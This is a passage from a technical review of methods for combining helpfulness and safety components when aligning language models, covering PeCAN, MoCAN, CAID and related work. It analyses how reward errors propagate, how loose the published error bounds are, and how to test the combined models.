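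|---|---|
| The components have different architectures or starting points | Skip merging and train on the joint objective |
| The linearity test passes and the merge meets the margin | Use the merge, subject to tests of its actual responses |
| The linearity test passes but the merge misses the margin | Recalculate λ and merge again |
| The linearity test fails | Train on the joint objective, starting from the merge |

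Training that starts from a merged model must still use the original reference model in its objective. If the merged model were also the reference, the optimum would apply the implicit rewards a second time and roughly double every exponent. Given Kim and colleagues' results, a team with several candidate merges should compare them after training each one briefly. It should also keep the untrained merge in case further training makes the model worse.

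## How errors in the component models reach the combined model

Training on pairs, distillation and merging all use the components' log ratios as if they were correct, so they pass the errors in those ratios on to the combined model, sometimes greatly amplified. If an ideal component i would have log ratio ℓ_i, the actual component has log ratio ℓ_i + e_i, where e_i is the error. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels, just as Z(x) does, so only differences in e_i between responses matter.

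### Where the errors come from

With few preference labels, chance disagreements push some reward gaps up and others down, and collecting more labels averages this out. Wrong labels shrink the gaps, and collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't correct this. If annotators enter the wrong label 10% of the time, a response that people prefer 88% of the time wins only 80% of the recorded comparisons, which reduces its apparent reward lead from 2 to 1.4. No response can win more than 90% of the recorded comparisons, so no lead can look larger than ln 9, or 2.2, however dangerous the other response is.

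Incomplete tuning and a wrong KL coefficient mainly change the scale of a component's log-probability ratio, which gives that component too much or too little influence on the combined model. Fitting an effective coefficient corrects only the uniform part of this error.

Errors are least predictable on responses unlike the training data, because no labels constrained the log ratios there. These errors can be positive or negative and of any size, and correcting the coefficient or adding more of the same data doesn't remove them.

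### How the weights enlarge or cancel errors

Let π* be the model that ideal components would produce at a given λ, and π̂ the model that the real components produce. Putting the errors into the product formula gives

π̂(y|x) ∝ π*(y|x) exp( e_r(x, y) + λ e_g(x, y) )

The combined model multiplies each component's error by that component's weight. If the safety model's log-probability ratio for a response is 0.5 too high, the response's probability relative to the others is 1.6 times what it should be at λ = 1 and 7.4 times what it should be at λ = 4. When the KL coefficients differ, the multipliers are β_r/β and λβ_g/β.

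These multipliers can be large. Huang and colleagues print sample answers from a PeCAN model with β = 0.025 and λ = 3.2. Its components used β = 0.1, so the corrected safety exponent is 4 × 3.2 = 12.8, and an error of 0.5 in the safety model's log-probability ratio changes a response's relative probability by a factor of about 600. Some answers contain broken phrases such as "I don against advise", but there are too few samples to establish the cause. Large exponents would explain the errors, since Liu and colleagues' chat model also began to produce garbled words at an exponent of 10, but a safety model tuned at β = 0.01 produced similar errors.

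The two components' errors can also add up or cancel. If σ_r and σ_g are the standard deviations of the errors across responses and ρ is their correlation, the combined error has standard deviation

√( σ_r² + λ²σ_g² + 2λρσ_rσ_g )

If each component's error has a standard deviation of 1 and λ = 1, the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.41 when the errors are uncorrelated, 1.73 when ρ = 0.5 and 1 when ρ = −0.5. Positive correlation is a real risk in PeCAN because both components start from the same reference model and learn from the same pairs of responses. If the helpfulness model favours long answers and the safety model favours short ones, these biases would partly cancel, but they would cancel fully only at one value of λ, which the margin will rarely produce.

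### A faulty safety model in the three-response example

Suppose the safety model gives the unsafe answer A a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.10, and B and C 0.40 each instead of 0.45. The helpfulness model is still correct. The table shows the results for this error and for the opposite one, in which the safety model gives A 0.05 and B and C 0.475 each. The last column shows the safety gain over the reference model, measured with the correct safety model in units of β.

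| Safety model and choice of λ | λ | Unsafe answer | Safe and helpful answer | Refusal | True safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 22% | 57% | 21% | 0.57 |
| Too lenient, λ unchanged | 1 | 39% | 44% | 17% | 0.21 |
| Too lenient, λ solved again for the same margin | 2.44 | 8% | 55% | 37% | 0.91 |
| Too lenient, margin set at 63% of the safety model's own gain | 1.38 | 28% | 50% | 22% | 0.46 |
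| Too strict, λ solved again for the same margin | 0.61 | 29% | 54% | 17% | 0.41 |

With λ unchanged, the lenient safety model raises the odds of A against each of the other answers by a factor of 2.25, and the unsafe rate rises from 22% to 39%. Solving for λ again pushes the rate below 22%, because the margin of 0.568 is now measured with the faulty model's log ratios. These are smaller, so meeting the same margin requires a larger change in behaviour. The correct safety model gains 0.907 over the reference, but the faulty one gains only 0.44 by its own measure, so the team's margin of 0.568 requires more safety than the faulty model itself has.

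The larger λ also explains the extra refusals. The faulty model still prefers C to B by the right amount, but λ multiplies this preference by 2.44 too. The combined model would easily pass a safety test, and only a test with harmless requests would reveal the problem.

Setting the margin as a share of the safety model's gain removes most of the overshoot but leaves the unsafe rate at 28%. It corrects the scale of the safety reward but can't correct how that reward varies between answers. The strict safety model lowers λ to 0.61 and raises the unsafe rate to 29%. This is a milder form of the earlier case, in which the safety model assigned the unsafe answer a probability of only 0.1%.

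### The stability theorem

Huang and colleagues prove a general limit on this kind of damage. They measure a component's accuracy by drawing pairs of responses from the reference model and comparing the estimated score gap with the true one. Write ĝ for the estimated safety reward. It has accuracy ε_g if

E[ ( [ĝ(x, y₁) − ĝ(x, y₀)] − [g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₀)] )² ] ≤ ε_g²

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs drawn independently from π_ref. The definition for the helpfulness reward, with accuracy ε_r, is the same. The gap error has a simple meaning, since ε_g/√2 limits the typical size of the safety error within a prompt.

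The short version of the theorem says that the combined model's safety gain falls below the margin by at most a multiple of ε_g, and its objective falls below the best possible by at most a multiple of ε_r. The detailed version, Theorem 5, supplies the multiples. They depend on the chi-square divergence, which measures how unevenly training has changed the probabilities:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[ ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )² ] − 1

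The divergence in the paper's proof is half of this standard one. In standard form, with π̂ now the model obtained by solving for λ with the estimated rewards and π* the solution of the true constrained problem, the theorem reads

safety gain of π̂ ≥ b − [ 1 + √(1 + χ²(π̂ ‖ π_ref)) ] ε_g/√2

objective of π̂ ≥ objective of π* − [ √(1 + χ²(π̂ ‖ π_ref)) + √(1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref)) ] ε_r/√2

The objective here is helpfulness minus the KL penalty. In the proof, the error on π̂'s responses becomes an average over reference responses, each weighted by π̂/π_ref. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds this average by the product of the size of the weights, which gives the chi-square factor, and the size of the error, which gives ε.

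The safety bound can be tightened. Subtracting each prompt's average error over reference responses leaves an error that averages zero under π_ref, so the bracket can shrink to √χ²(π̂ ‖ π_ref). For the strict safety model in the table, the published bound on the shortfall is 0.80, the tighter bound is 0.20, and the actual shortfall is 0.16.

The theorem needs several assumptions, and some are hard to satisfy:

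- **Accurate rewards.** Huang and colleagues support this with an existing result for rewards fitted by maximum likelihood, in which four times as many preference pairs halve ε. The result requires bounded rewards and independent labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, on responses from the reference model. The candidate rewards must also include the true one, so it doesn't cover consistently wrong labels or a network that can't express the reward.
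- **A reachable margin.** Some model must exceed the margin according to the estimated scores. A faulty safety model can make a reasonable margin look impossible.
- **Exact optimisation.** The team must find the exact λ for the estimated rewards and train to the exact optimum. Sampling errors, including an error in d, are extra.
- **A true optimum that still qualifies.** The ideal model π* must also meet the margin when the faulty safety model does the scoring.

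The objective guarantee depends heavily on the last assumption, which is easy to overlook. If the margin affects the solution, π* meets it exactly, so any error that lowers π*'s estimated safety gain, even slightly, breaks the assumption. For example, the lenient safety model estimates that gain at 0.34, well below the required 0.568.

The helpfulness model in the example has no error, so ε_r = 0 and the formula would give zero loss in the objective. But the combined model with λ = 2.44 scores 0.44β below π* because the faulty safety model makes it less helpful. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose conditions don't hold here, but it does mean that a team can't treat safety errors as harmless to helpfulness.

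### Why accuracy on reference samples is not enough

The accuracy definition averages over responses the reference model writes, but the combined model may write very different ones. Suppose the safety model overrates one response by 5 and rates all the others correctly, and the reference model writes that response once in 1,000 times. The accuracy ε_g is then only 0.22 in units of β, and most samples of 128 responses would not include the overrated one.

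Training makes the overrated response more likely. With λ = 1 and no other rewards, the error multiplies the response's probability relative to other responses by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 13%. With λ = 2, its probability rises to 96%, and the average safety error on the combined model's own output is about 4.8, although the error on reference samples hasn't changed.

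The chi-square factor captures this growth. In the example with λ = 1, χ² is about 16.5, and the tighter form of the bound gives 0.64, which is exactly the rise in average error, so the bound can be reached. It fails to be useful mainly because the factor is unknown in advance and can be very large. For any model, 1 + χ² is at least the exponential of the KL divergence from the reference, so a KL divergence of 10 implies a multiplier of at least e⁵.

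Huang and colleagues point out that the chi-square divergences are finite if all the rewards are bounded, but they can still be very large at realistic settings. Their explicit safety scores covered a range of about 40, so with β = 0.1 and λ = 1 the safety term alone could multiply one response's probability by e⁴⁰⁰ relative to another's. The theorem therefore explains how errors grow but does not provide a usable figure for a safety case.

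### The bound for multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues prove an error bound for MOD under a stricter assumption. For every prompt and response, each component's log-probability must be within L of the ideal component's. The KL divergence D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_i) must also be at most C for both the real and the ideal components. If the weights sum to one, the combined model's performance then falls short of the optimum by at most 2e^C L.

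C is probably not small for a safety component, although the KL penalty and early stopping are expected to keep it small by holding the components near the reference model. D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_g), the quantity d, reached 6.2 in the earlier case where safety tuning cut the probability of the unsafe answer to one in a million. The factor e^C is then about 490.

If performance is measured by the joint objective, a shorter argument gives a bound without this factor. The shortfall equals β D_KL(π̂ ‖ π*). The weighted component errors change each response's log-probability by at most L before normalization, and normalization changes it by at most L more, so the shortfall is at most 2βL. With PeCAN's weights and component errors of at most L_r and L_g, the bound becomes 2β(L_r + λL_g), so λ again multiplies the safety error.

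Both bounds are loose even in the three-response example, where the lenient safety model has L = ln 2, about 0.69. With weights of one half each, the published bound allows a loss of 2.3 and the shorter argument allows 1.4, but the actual loss is 0.02. L is far larger for real responses, since an error of only 0.05 per token in one direction adds up to 20 over 400 tokens. Sampling cannot confirm a value of L, because the limit must hold for every possible response. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis mostly leaves out the approximation error of a real network.

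PeCAN's theorem uses an average error that a team could estimate with enough labels, but multiplies it by a factor that training can increase. MOD's bound avoids that increase by assuming that no response has a large error.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

The size of the errors on new text has to be measured. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward. In 2024, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* trained both DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward from three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run used one of three preference datasets, and the tests covered held-out pairs from that dataset and pairs from five others.

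The explicit and implicit rewards performed about equally well on familiar data, where the explicit reward was ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward won more than 90% of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit reward also did worse in separate tests where only the prompts or only the model that wrote the responses changed.

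Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same starting model, with the same data and loss, so the two differed only in how they produced a score. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole response. They ran the experiments three times on each of six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy at picking the better response.

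| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

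The implicit reward is least accurate when the meaning stays familiar but the wording changes. In a smaller experiment that isolated this effect, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and both rewards were trained to prefer four fixed ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Both were perfect on those eight responses. On paraphrases, the explicit reward stayed perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time because it almost always preferred disagreement.

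Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step changes the reward of another response. For an explicit reward, the change depends on how similar that response's representation is to those of the preferred and rejected responses, so the rewards of paraphrases tend to rise or fall together. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the tokens match. Training on "I refuse" can lower the reward of "I decline", because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the alternatives in the same position, and close synonyms are often the most likely alternatives.

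In the extreme case where responses are one token long and the internal representations stay fixed, an implicit reward provably never does better than chance on tokens absent from training, while an explicit reward can still succeed. Real responses are usually longer and training usually changes the representations, so this result supports the explanation but does not predict the size of the effect.

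An implicit reward can identify correct responses that its model can't generate. This is evidence against the explanation that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested that explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward identified correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, although its model couldn't generate a single correct route. The use of partial responses and the division by the reference model didn't explain the worse performance either.

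The 2024 paper found no difference on held-out pairs, but the later one found a gap of more than ten points for chat. The later paper also found that the implicit reward was better on mathematics and code after training on chat, and left the reason to future work. The choice of test data probably matters, since the 2024 tests moved between sets of conversations, answers and summaries. The 2024 paper also used different learning rates and training lengths for the two kinds of reward, which might have narrowed the gap on familiar data.

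Neither study used a safety component for combination, but such a component has to handle changes in wording, because a refusal can take many forms and an unsafe answer can use the vocabulary of a safe one. PeCAN also needs the log ratios on two kinds of text. It calculates λ from fresh reference responses, whose wording is new to the components, and creates its pseudo-preferences on pairs that the components were tuned on. The ratios may be much more reliable on these pairs than on the fresh responses, in which case λ is wrong for the labels it helps to produce.

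### What miscalibration adds

Calibration is closer than accuracy to what ε measures because it depends on the size of each score gap. PeCAN's DPO components were less well calibrated overall than two explicit score models. In Appendix M of the PeCAN paper, Huang and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for why PeCAN performed slightly worse than MoCAN. They attribute the difference mainly to components whose log ratios poorly reflect the true preferences.

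The explanation is plausible, but the evidence consists of diagrams that plot predicted against actual win rates, without a numerical calibration error. No experiment corrects the calibration and retrains PeCAN. The explicit models also came from an earlier project, so their training may account for part of their advantage.

An overconfident component has too much influence on the combined model. If it predicts an 88% chance of winning for responses that actually win 73% of the time, the gap between its rewards for the two responses in a pair is 2 when it should be 1, so it has twice the influence it should. But good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful reward, because a component that predicts 50% for every pair can be perfectly calibrated and still give no information about which response is better.

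### Which remedies are worth using

Clipping the log ratios limits the damage from extreme errors. If the response overrated by 5 has a true log ratio of zero, capping its log ratio at 3 would lower its share from 13% to 2%. The cap would not correct the lenient safety model, whose log ratios are all below 1 in absolute value. It also removes real differences between log ratios beyond the limit. Clipping takes almost no computing time and suits a team that has found a few implausible values, but Huang and colleagues did not test it.

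A stronger KL penalty reduces every exponent and therefore every error. Doubling the combined model's β would lower the same response's share from 13% to about 1%. The correct part of each reward also shrinks, so PeCAN raises λ to restore the safety margin. In the three-response example with correct components, doubling β halves the helpfulness exponent, but λ rises to 1.53, so the safety exponent falls only from 1 to 0.76. The penalty therefore reduces helpfulness errors more than safety errors.

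Averaging several safety models reduces only the errors they don't share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the standard deviation of the error by 21%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Using different random seeds would reduce chance errors from limited labels, but probably not the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found across three model families. Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning that the team shouldn't trust a response's score.

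A team that still has the preference pairs used to align its component models would do better to train explicit reward models on them and use MoCAN. The controlled comparison by Razin and colleagues supports this for conversation, where an explicit reward was ten points more accurate than an implicit reward trained on the same data. The case is weaker if the combined model will be used on subjects far from the training data, where the implicit reward sometimes did better.

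The most direct remedy is to collect new human labels on the combined model's own responses, since these measure the error where training has moved the model. The labels need to come from people or from a more reliable scorer. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared explicit and implicit rewards for labeling new responses in further rounds of DPO. After ordinary DPO, a 2-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with explicit-reward labels, but only to 11.1% with implicit-reward labels. Neither version used new human labels, so this is only indirect evidence for them, but it suggests that generating new responses helps less when the same faulty ratio scores them.

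With about 400 new comparisons, the team could measure the safety ratio's accuracy to within 5 percentage points. That many would be enough to detect a fall from 75% on held-out pairs to 60% on the combined model's responses, but probably too few to retrain the safety model. If the team retrains it, the next combined model will move towards different responses, and those will need labels too.

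## Testing the combined model and reading the published results

The theoretical error bounds are too loose to certify a combined model, so a team has to sample the model's responses and have them judged. One test at the calculated λ can show that there is a problem but not what caused it. Training at several values of λ is more informative, because a bad component, a bad λ and failed optimisation produce different patterns of results.

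### A test procedure

1. Before training, set aside three groups of prompts: dangerous requests, harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and ordinary requests. None should appear in the pairs that trained the components or the combined model.
2. Train the combined model at about five values of λ, including zero, the calculated value and at least one value above it. Keep β, the pairs and the number of passes the same.
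3. Sample responses from each combined model. With the same settings, sample from the reference model, both components, a weight merge at each λ, and a model trained with explicit rewards.
4. Record three rates for each model: unsafe answers to dangerous requests, refusals of harmless requests, and wins over the reference model on ordinary requests.
5. Average the safety log ratio over the combined model's responses, add d, and compare this gain with the safety margin. Use prompts like those behind the calculation of λ.
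6. Plot helpfulness against the rate of unsafe answers, with one curve for each method. Make a second plot with needless refusals in place of unsafe answers.

Training at five values of λ takes 75 hours at 15 hours per run. A team with less time can train only at zero and at the calculated λ, then use weight merges to estimate the rest of the curve roughly.

The two components also provide a baseline that needs no further training: picking one of them at random for each request. The average rates would then lie on the straight line between the components' points on the plot. If the combined model does no better than this line, the only benefit of training it is storing one model instead of two.

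Unsafe answers and needless refusals need separate measurements because a model that refuses everything never gives an unsafe answer. Harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", are good tests for needless refusals, and XSTest is a published test suite for this. Reflection AI reports both rates for Beam.

The judge model should not be one that supplied scores for training. Training favours whatever a scorer overrates, so the same scorer will overrate the result. Two judge models from different developers are better than one, and people should check a few hundred of their verdicts. For comparisons, the judge should see each pair of responses in both orders, in case it favours the first. For safety, a yes-or-no question about whether the response gives real help with a harmful act is clearer than a score out of ten.

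With 500 dangerous prompts, an unsafe rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Finding no unsafe answers to 300 prompts shows only that the rate is probably below 1%.

### Which fault the results point to

At λ = 0, the joint optimum is the helpfulness model, whatever its quality. So if the combined model trained at λ = 0 is clearly worse than the helpfulness model, the problem is in the training or the choice of pairs.

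A second check uses the combined score without training. The team samples 64 responses per prompt from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest combined score. If these responses are better than the trained model's, the problem is probably in the training. If they have the same defects, the cause is more likely to be the component models or λ.

| Result | Most likely fault | Next step |
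|---|---|---|
| The model trained at λ = 0 is worse than the helpfulness model | Optimisation | Train for longer or widen the range of pairs |
| The gain in log ratios misses the margin, but selecting from 64 responses works well | Optimisation | The same |
| The gain meets the margin, but judges find many unsafe answers | Safety model | Collect human labels on these answers and retrain it |
| Every λ gives too many unsafe answers or too many needless refusals | Safety model, if the optimisation checks pass | Check whether it scores refusals above safe, helpful answers |
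| Another λ gives a good balance, but the calculated one doesn't | λ | Check the margin, d, the KL coefficients and the number of responses per prompt |
| The whole curve is worse than the curve for explicit rewards | One or both components | Compare their accuracy with that of the explicit reward models |

Optimisation is the first thing to check, because the other rows assume training came close to its target. Faults can also occur together. For example, a lenient safety model can lead to a λ that is too high.

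### How PeCAN performed in 2024

In 2024, Huang and colleagues published results from applying PeCAN to the Alpaca model with one safety constraint and about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They also tested MoCAN, which works the same way but uses explicit reward and safety models.

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with DPO models tuned for helpfulness alone or safety alone, and with Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF. According to Chittepu and colleagues, Safe RLHF learns a reward model from helpfulness labels and a cost model from harmfulness labels, then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. It uses PPO and adjusts λ during training. Huang and colleagues used the published Safe RLHF model, beaver-7b-v1.0, and took MoCAN's two score models from the same project. Safe RLHF was trained on a much larger dataset, so the comparison is not fully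 controlled.

GPT-4-turbo compared each model's answers with those of the untuned Alpaca model, separately for helpfulness and safety. For both PeCAN and MoCAN, a higher λ generally made answers safer but less helpful. MoCAN had the best safety at any given level of helpfulness. PeCAN did slightly worse, but Huang and colleagues published the win rates only as points on a plot, so the exact difference is unclear.

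Their explanation, that the component models were imperfect, fits the pattern. An error in λ alone would move PeCAN along its own trade-off curve rather than below MoCAN's. Optimisation is also a less likely cause, because both methods used the same final training settings at β = 0.1. Chance is harder to rule out. Huang and colleagues followed the evaluation procedure of Wachi and colleagues, whose safety test had only 83 prompts. If both groups used the same prompts, a gap of a few points could be noise.

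The judge's instructions also make the safety result harder to interpret. The safety template lists 14 kinds of harm, but it begins with an instruction to evaluate "helpfulness and quality" and adds that a response that already meets the safety criteria should try to be more helpful. The safety win rate therefore partly measures helpfulness, and the evaluation has no separate test for needless refusals.

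Win rates also don't show whether a winning answer is still harmful. In the published answers to a request for help with a phishing email, Alpaca's gave instructions. MoCAN's began with a warning that such an email would be illegal, then described what makes one convincing. PeCAN's advised against sending one "without first obtaining the consent of the affected parties" and suggested legitimate ways to collect information. The MoCAN and PeCAN answers could both count as wins over Alpaca's, although MoCAN's still gives some help with the crime.

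Huang and colleagues claim to cut running time by at least 25%. They compare 15 hours per model with 20 hours for an earlier constrained method, which ran on a faster graphics card. This comparison applies to MoCAN when its score models already exist. A team that must also train PeCAN's two components needs three runs, or about 45 hours. That is within the 40 to 60 hours Huang and colleagues estimate for Safe RLHF, whose developers did not report a time. PeCAN therefore saves time mainly when its components already exist.

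### The margin test covered only MoCAN

Huang and colleagues tested whether MoCAN improved safety as much as the calculation of λ predicted. They trained a model at each of eight values of λ and scored each model's answers to the test prompts.

| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
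| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight intervals contain the prediction, and the other two lie slightly above it. This is good evidence that a team can predict the effect of λ before training. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because the same safety model determined λ, helped label the training pairs and measured the result.

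"One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization" doesn't show whether PeCAN meets its safety margin in practice. It leaves PeCAN out of this test because PeCAN doesn't use reward and safety models. But measuring PeCAN's safety gain in log ratios would have shown whether training reached its target. Scoring PeCAN's responses with MoCAN's safety model would have been a more independent check, although that model's units differ from those of PeCAN's margin.

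### The dispute over solving for λ once

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, argue that solving for λ once is not optimal for a real network. The calculation assumes that the combined model can reach any distribution. A network can't, so its best λ may differ from the calculated one. Three of the paper's six authors also worked on PeCAN.

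Suppose that, in the three-response example, the network can reach only half of every intended log ratio. At λ = 1 it gives the unsafe answer 35% of the time instead of 22%, and its safety gain is 0.31 instead of the required 0.57. Raising λ to 1.53 restores the required gain and lowers unsafe answers to 23%. But refusals rise to 27%, and the network gives the safe and helpful answer only 49% of the time, compared with 57% at the true optimum. Adjusting λ can therefore restore the average safety gain without recovering all the helpfulness lost to the network's limits.

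Zhang and colleagues propose constrained alignment via iterative dualization (CAID), which alternates between two steps:

1. Sample responses from the current model, measure its safety gain, and raise λ if the gain is below the margin or lower λ if it is above.
2. Create new pseudo-preferences with the updated λ and train the model on them.

In the safety experiments, each round used 64 responses to each of 600 prompts and one pass over the training data. CAID made as many passes as the one-time method and started from the λ that the one-time method had calculated.

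**The theory supports both methods.** Zhang and colleagues assume that for any target distribution, some setting of the network's weights comes within ν of it. Here ν limits both the total difference in probabilities and the difference in KL divergence from the reference model. For one constraint, the safety gain of the one-time method then differs from that of the true optimum by at most

√( 2L (M + β + Mλ) ν )

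where M is the largest size of any score and L is the largest curvature of the dual function. The bound for CAID is

2 √( (L + L²/μ) (M + β + Mλ_p) ν )

where μ is the curvature at the calculated λ and λ_p is the best weight for the network. Both bounds shrink to zero as the network becomes more expressive. But L is at least as large as μ, so if the two weights are similar, CAID's bound is at least twice the other one. A looser bound doesn't make CAID worse, but the theorems give no reason to expect it to be better.

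The bounds are also too loose to use as guarantees. With scores between −20 and 20, β = 0.1, λ = 1 and ν = 0.01, the one-time bound could allow an error of 57 points on a 40-point scale. Both theorems also assume that training finds the best weights the network allows, so they don't cover a run that stops early.

CAID did better than the one-time method in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who used the same Alpaca model, dataset and explicit score models as the MoCAN experiments, with safety margins from 3 to 9. CAID's measured gains were closer to the required ones, while the one-time method tended to miss the smaller margins and overshoot the larger ones. CAID was also more helpful at the same level of safety. At a margin of 5, it produced more answers with safety scores near 20 and fewer below −20. The earlier MoCAN test stopped at a margin of 5.4, so it could not have shown an overshoot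 at 8 or 9.

Limits on what the network can represent may explain only part of the difference. Sampling too few responses per prompt also makes λ too high, which could cause the same overshoot. CAID avoids that bias because it measures the trained model directly. It also draws new labels in every round, which makes their noise harder to memorise. A fairer comparison would redraw the labels for both methods and change only whether λ is updated. The main results also rely on the score models that guided training.

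The one-time method still saves a good deal of work because it needs no sampling during training, while each CAID round requires another 38,400 responses and their safety scores. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also describes the one-time method as more stable to train than methods that update the model and λ repeatedly. For CAID with sampling noise, Zhang and colleagues analyse convergence for the best round, which may not be the last, so a team should save and test the model from every round.

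The objection also matters less when there is no network to train, as in the best-of-20 sampling of Chittepu and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a version for log ratios, called PeCAID. It measures safety as the average safety log ratio over the current model's responses, plus d, a check that the PeCAN experiments left out. This would detect a model that had fallen short of its target, but it wouldn't detect errors in the safety model itself. The main experiments use explicit scores, so they don't show how much repeated updates would help PeCAN.

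### More constraints and newer models

Zhang and colleagues also tested two constraints at once. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, then used CAID to increase helpfulness while requiring gains in harmlessness and humour. The model generally met both requirements across 14 combinations, six of which appear below.

| Harmlessness gain required | Humour gain required | Helpfulness gain |
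|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

With the harmlessness requirement held at 0.30, raising the humour requirement from 0.30 to 1.20 reduced the helpfulness gain by only 0.15. Raising the harmlessness requirement had a much larger effect. Between the fourth and fifth rows, it rises by 0.40 and the humour requirement by only 0.10, yet the helpfulness gain falls by 0.50. Separate margins show differences that a single combined score would hide. This experiment also used explicit reward models for both training and measurement.

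Teams that have reward models now have a stronger alternative. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model that takes the desired weights in its prompt, for example 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Their method, MAESTRO, uses reinforcement learning and focuses on the weightings where the model currently performs worst. They report that, in tests with up to three objectives, it matched or beat both merged experts and models trained separately for each weighting. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half the time of any alternative tested. If these results hold up, a team with reliable reward models has little reason to train separate experts and combine them afterwards. MAESTRO as it stands can't be used by a team that has only the finished component models.

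None of these experiments tests implicit rewards from a helpfulness model and a safety model on a current model, with several constraints, or under systematic attack. In MAESTRO, "adversarial" refers to how the weights are chosen, not to hostile prompts. Huang and colleagues print some answers to red-team prompts, which are written to provoke unsafe responses, but they don't report how often such prompts succeed. A team using PeCAN should therefore also test attack versions of its own dangerous prompts, starting with paraphrases and translations, since implicit rewards are often less reliable on unfamiliar wording.
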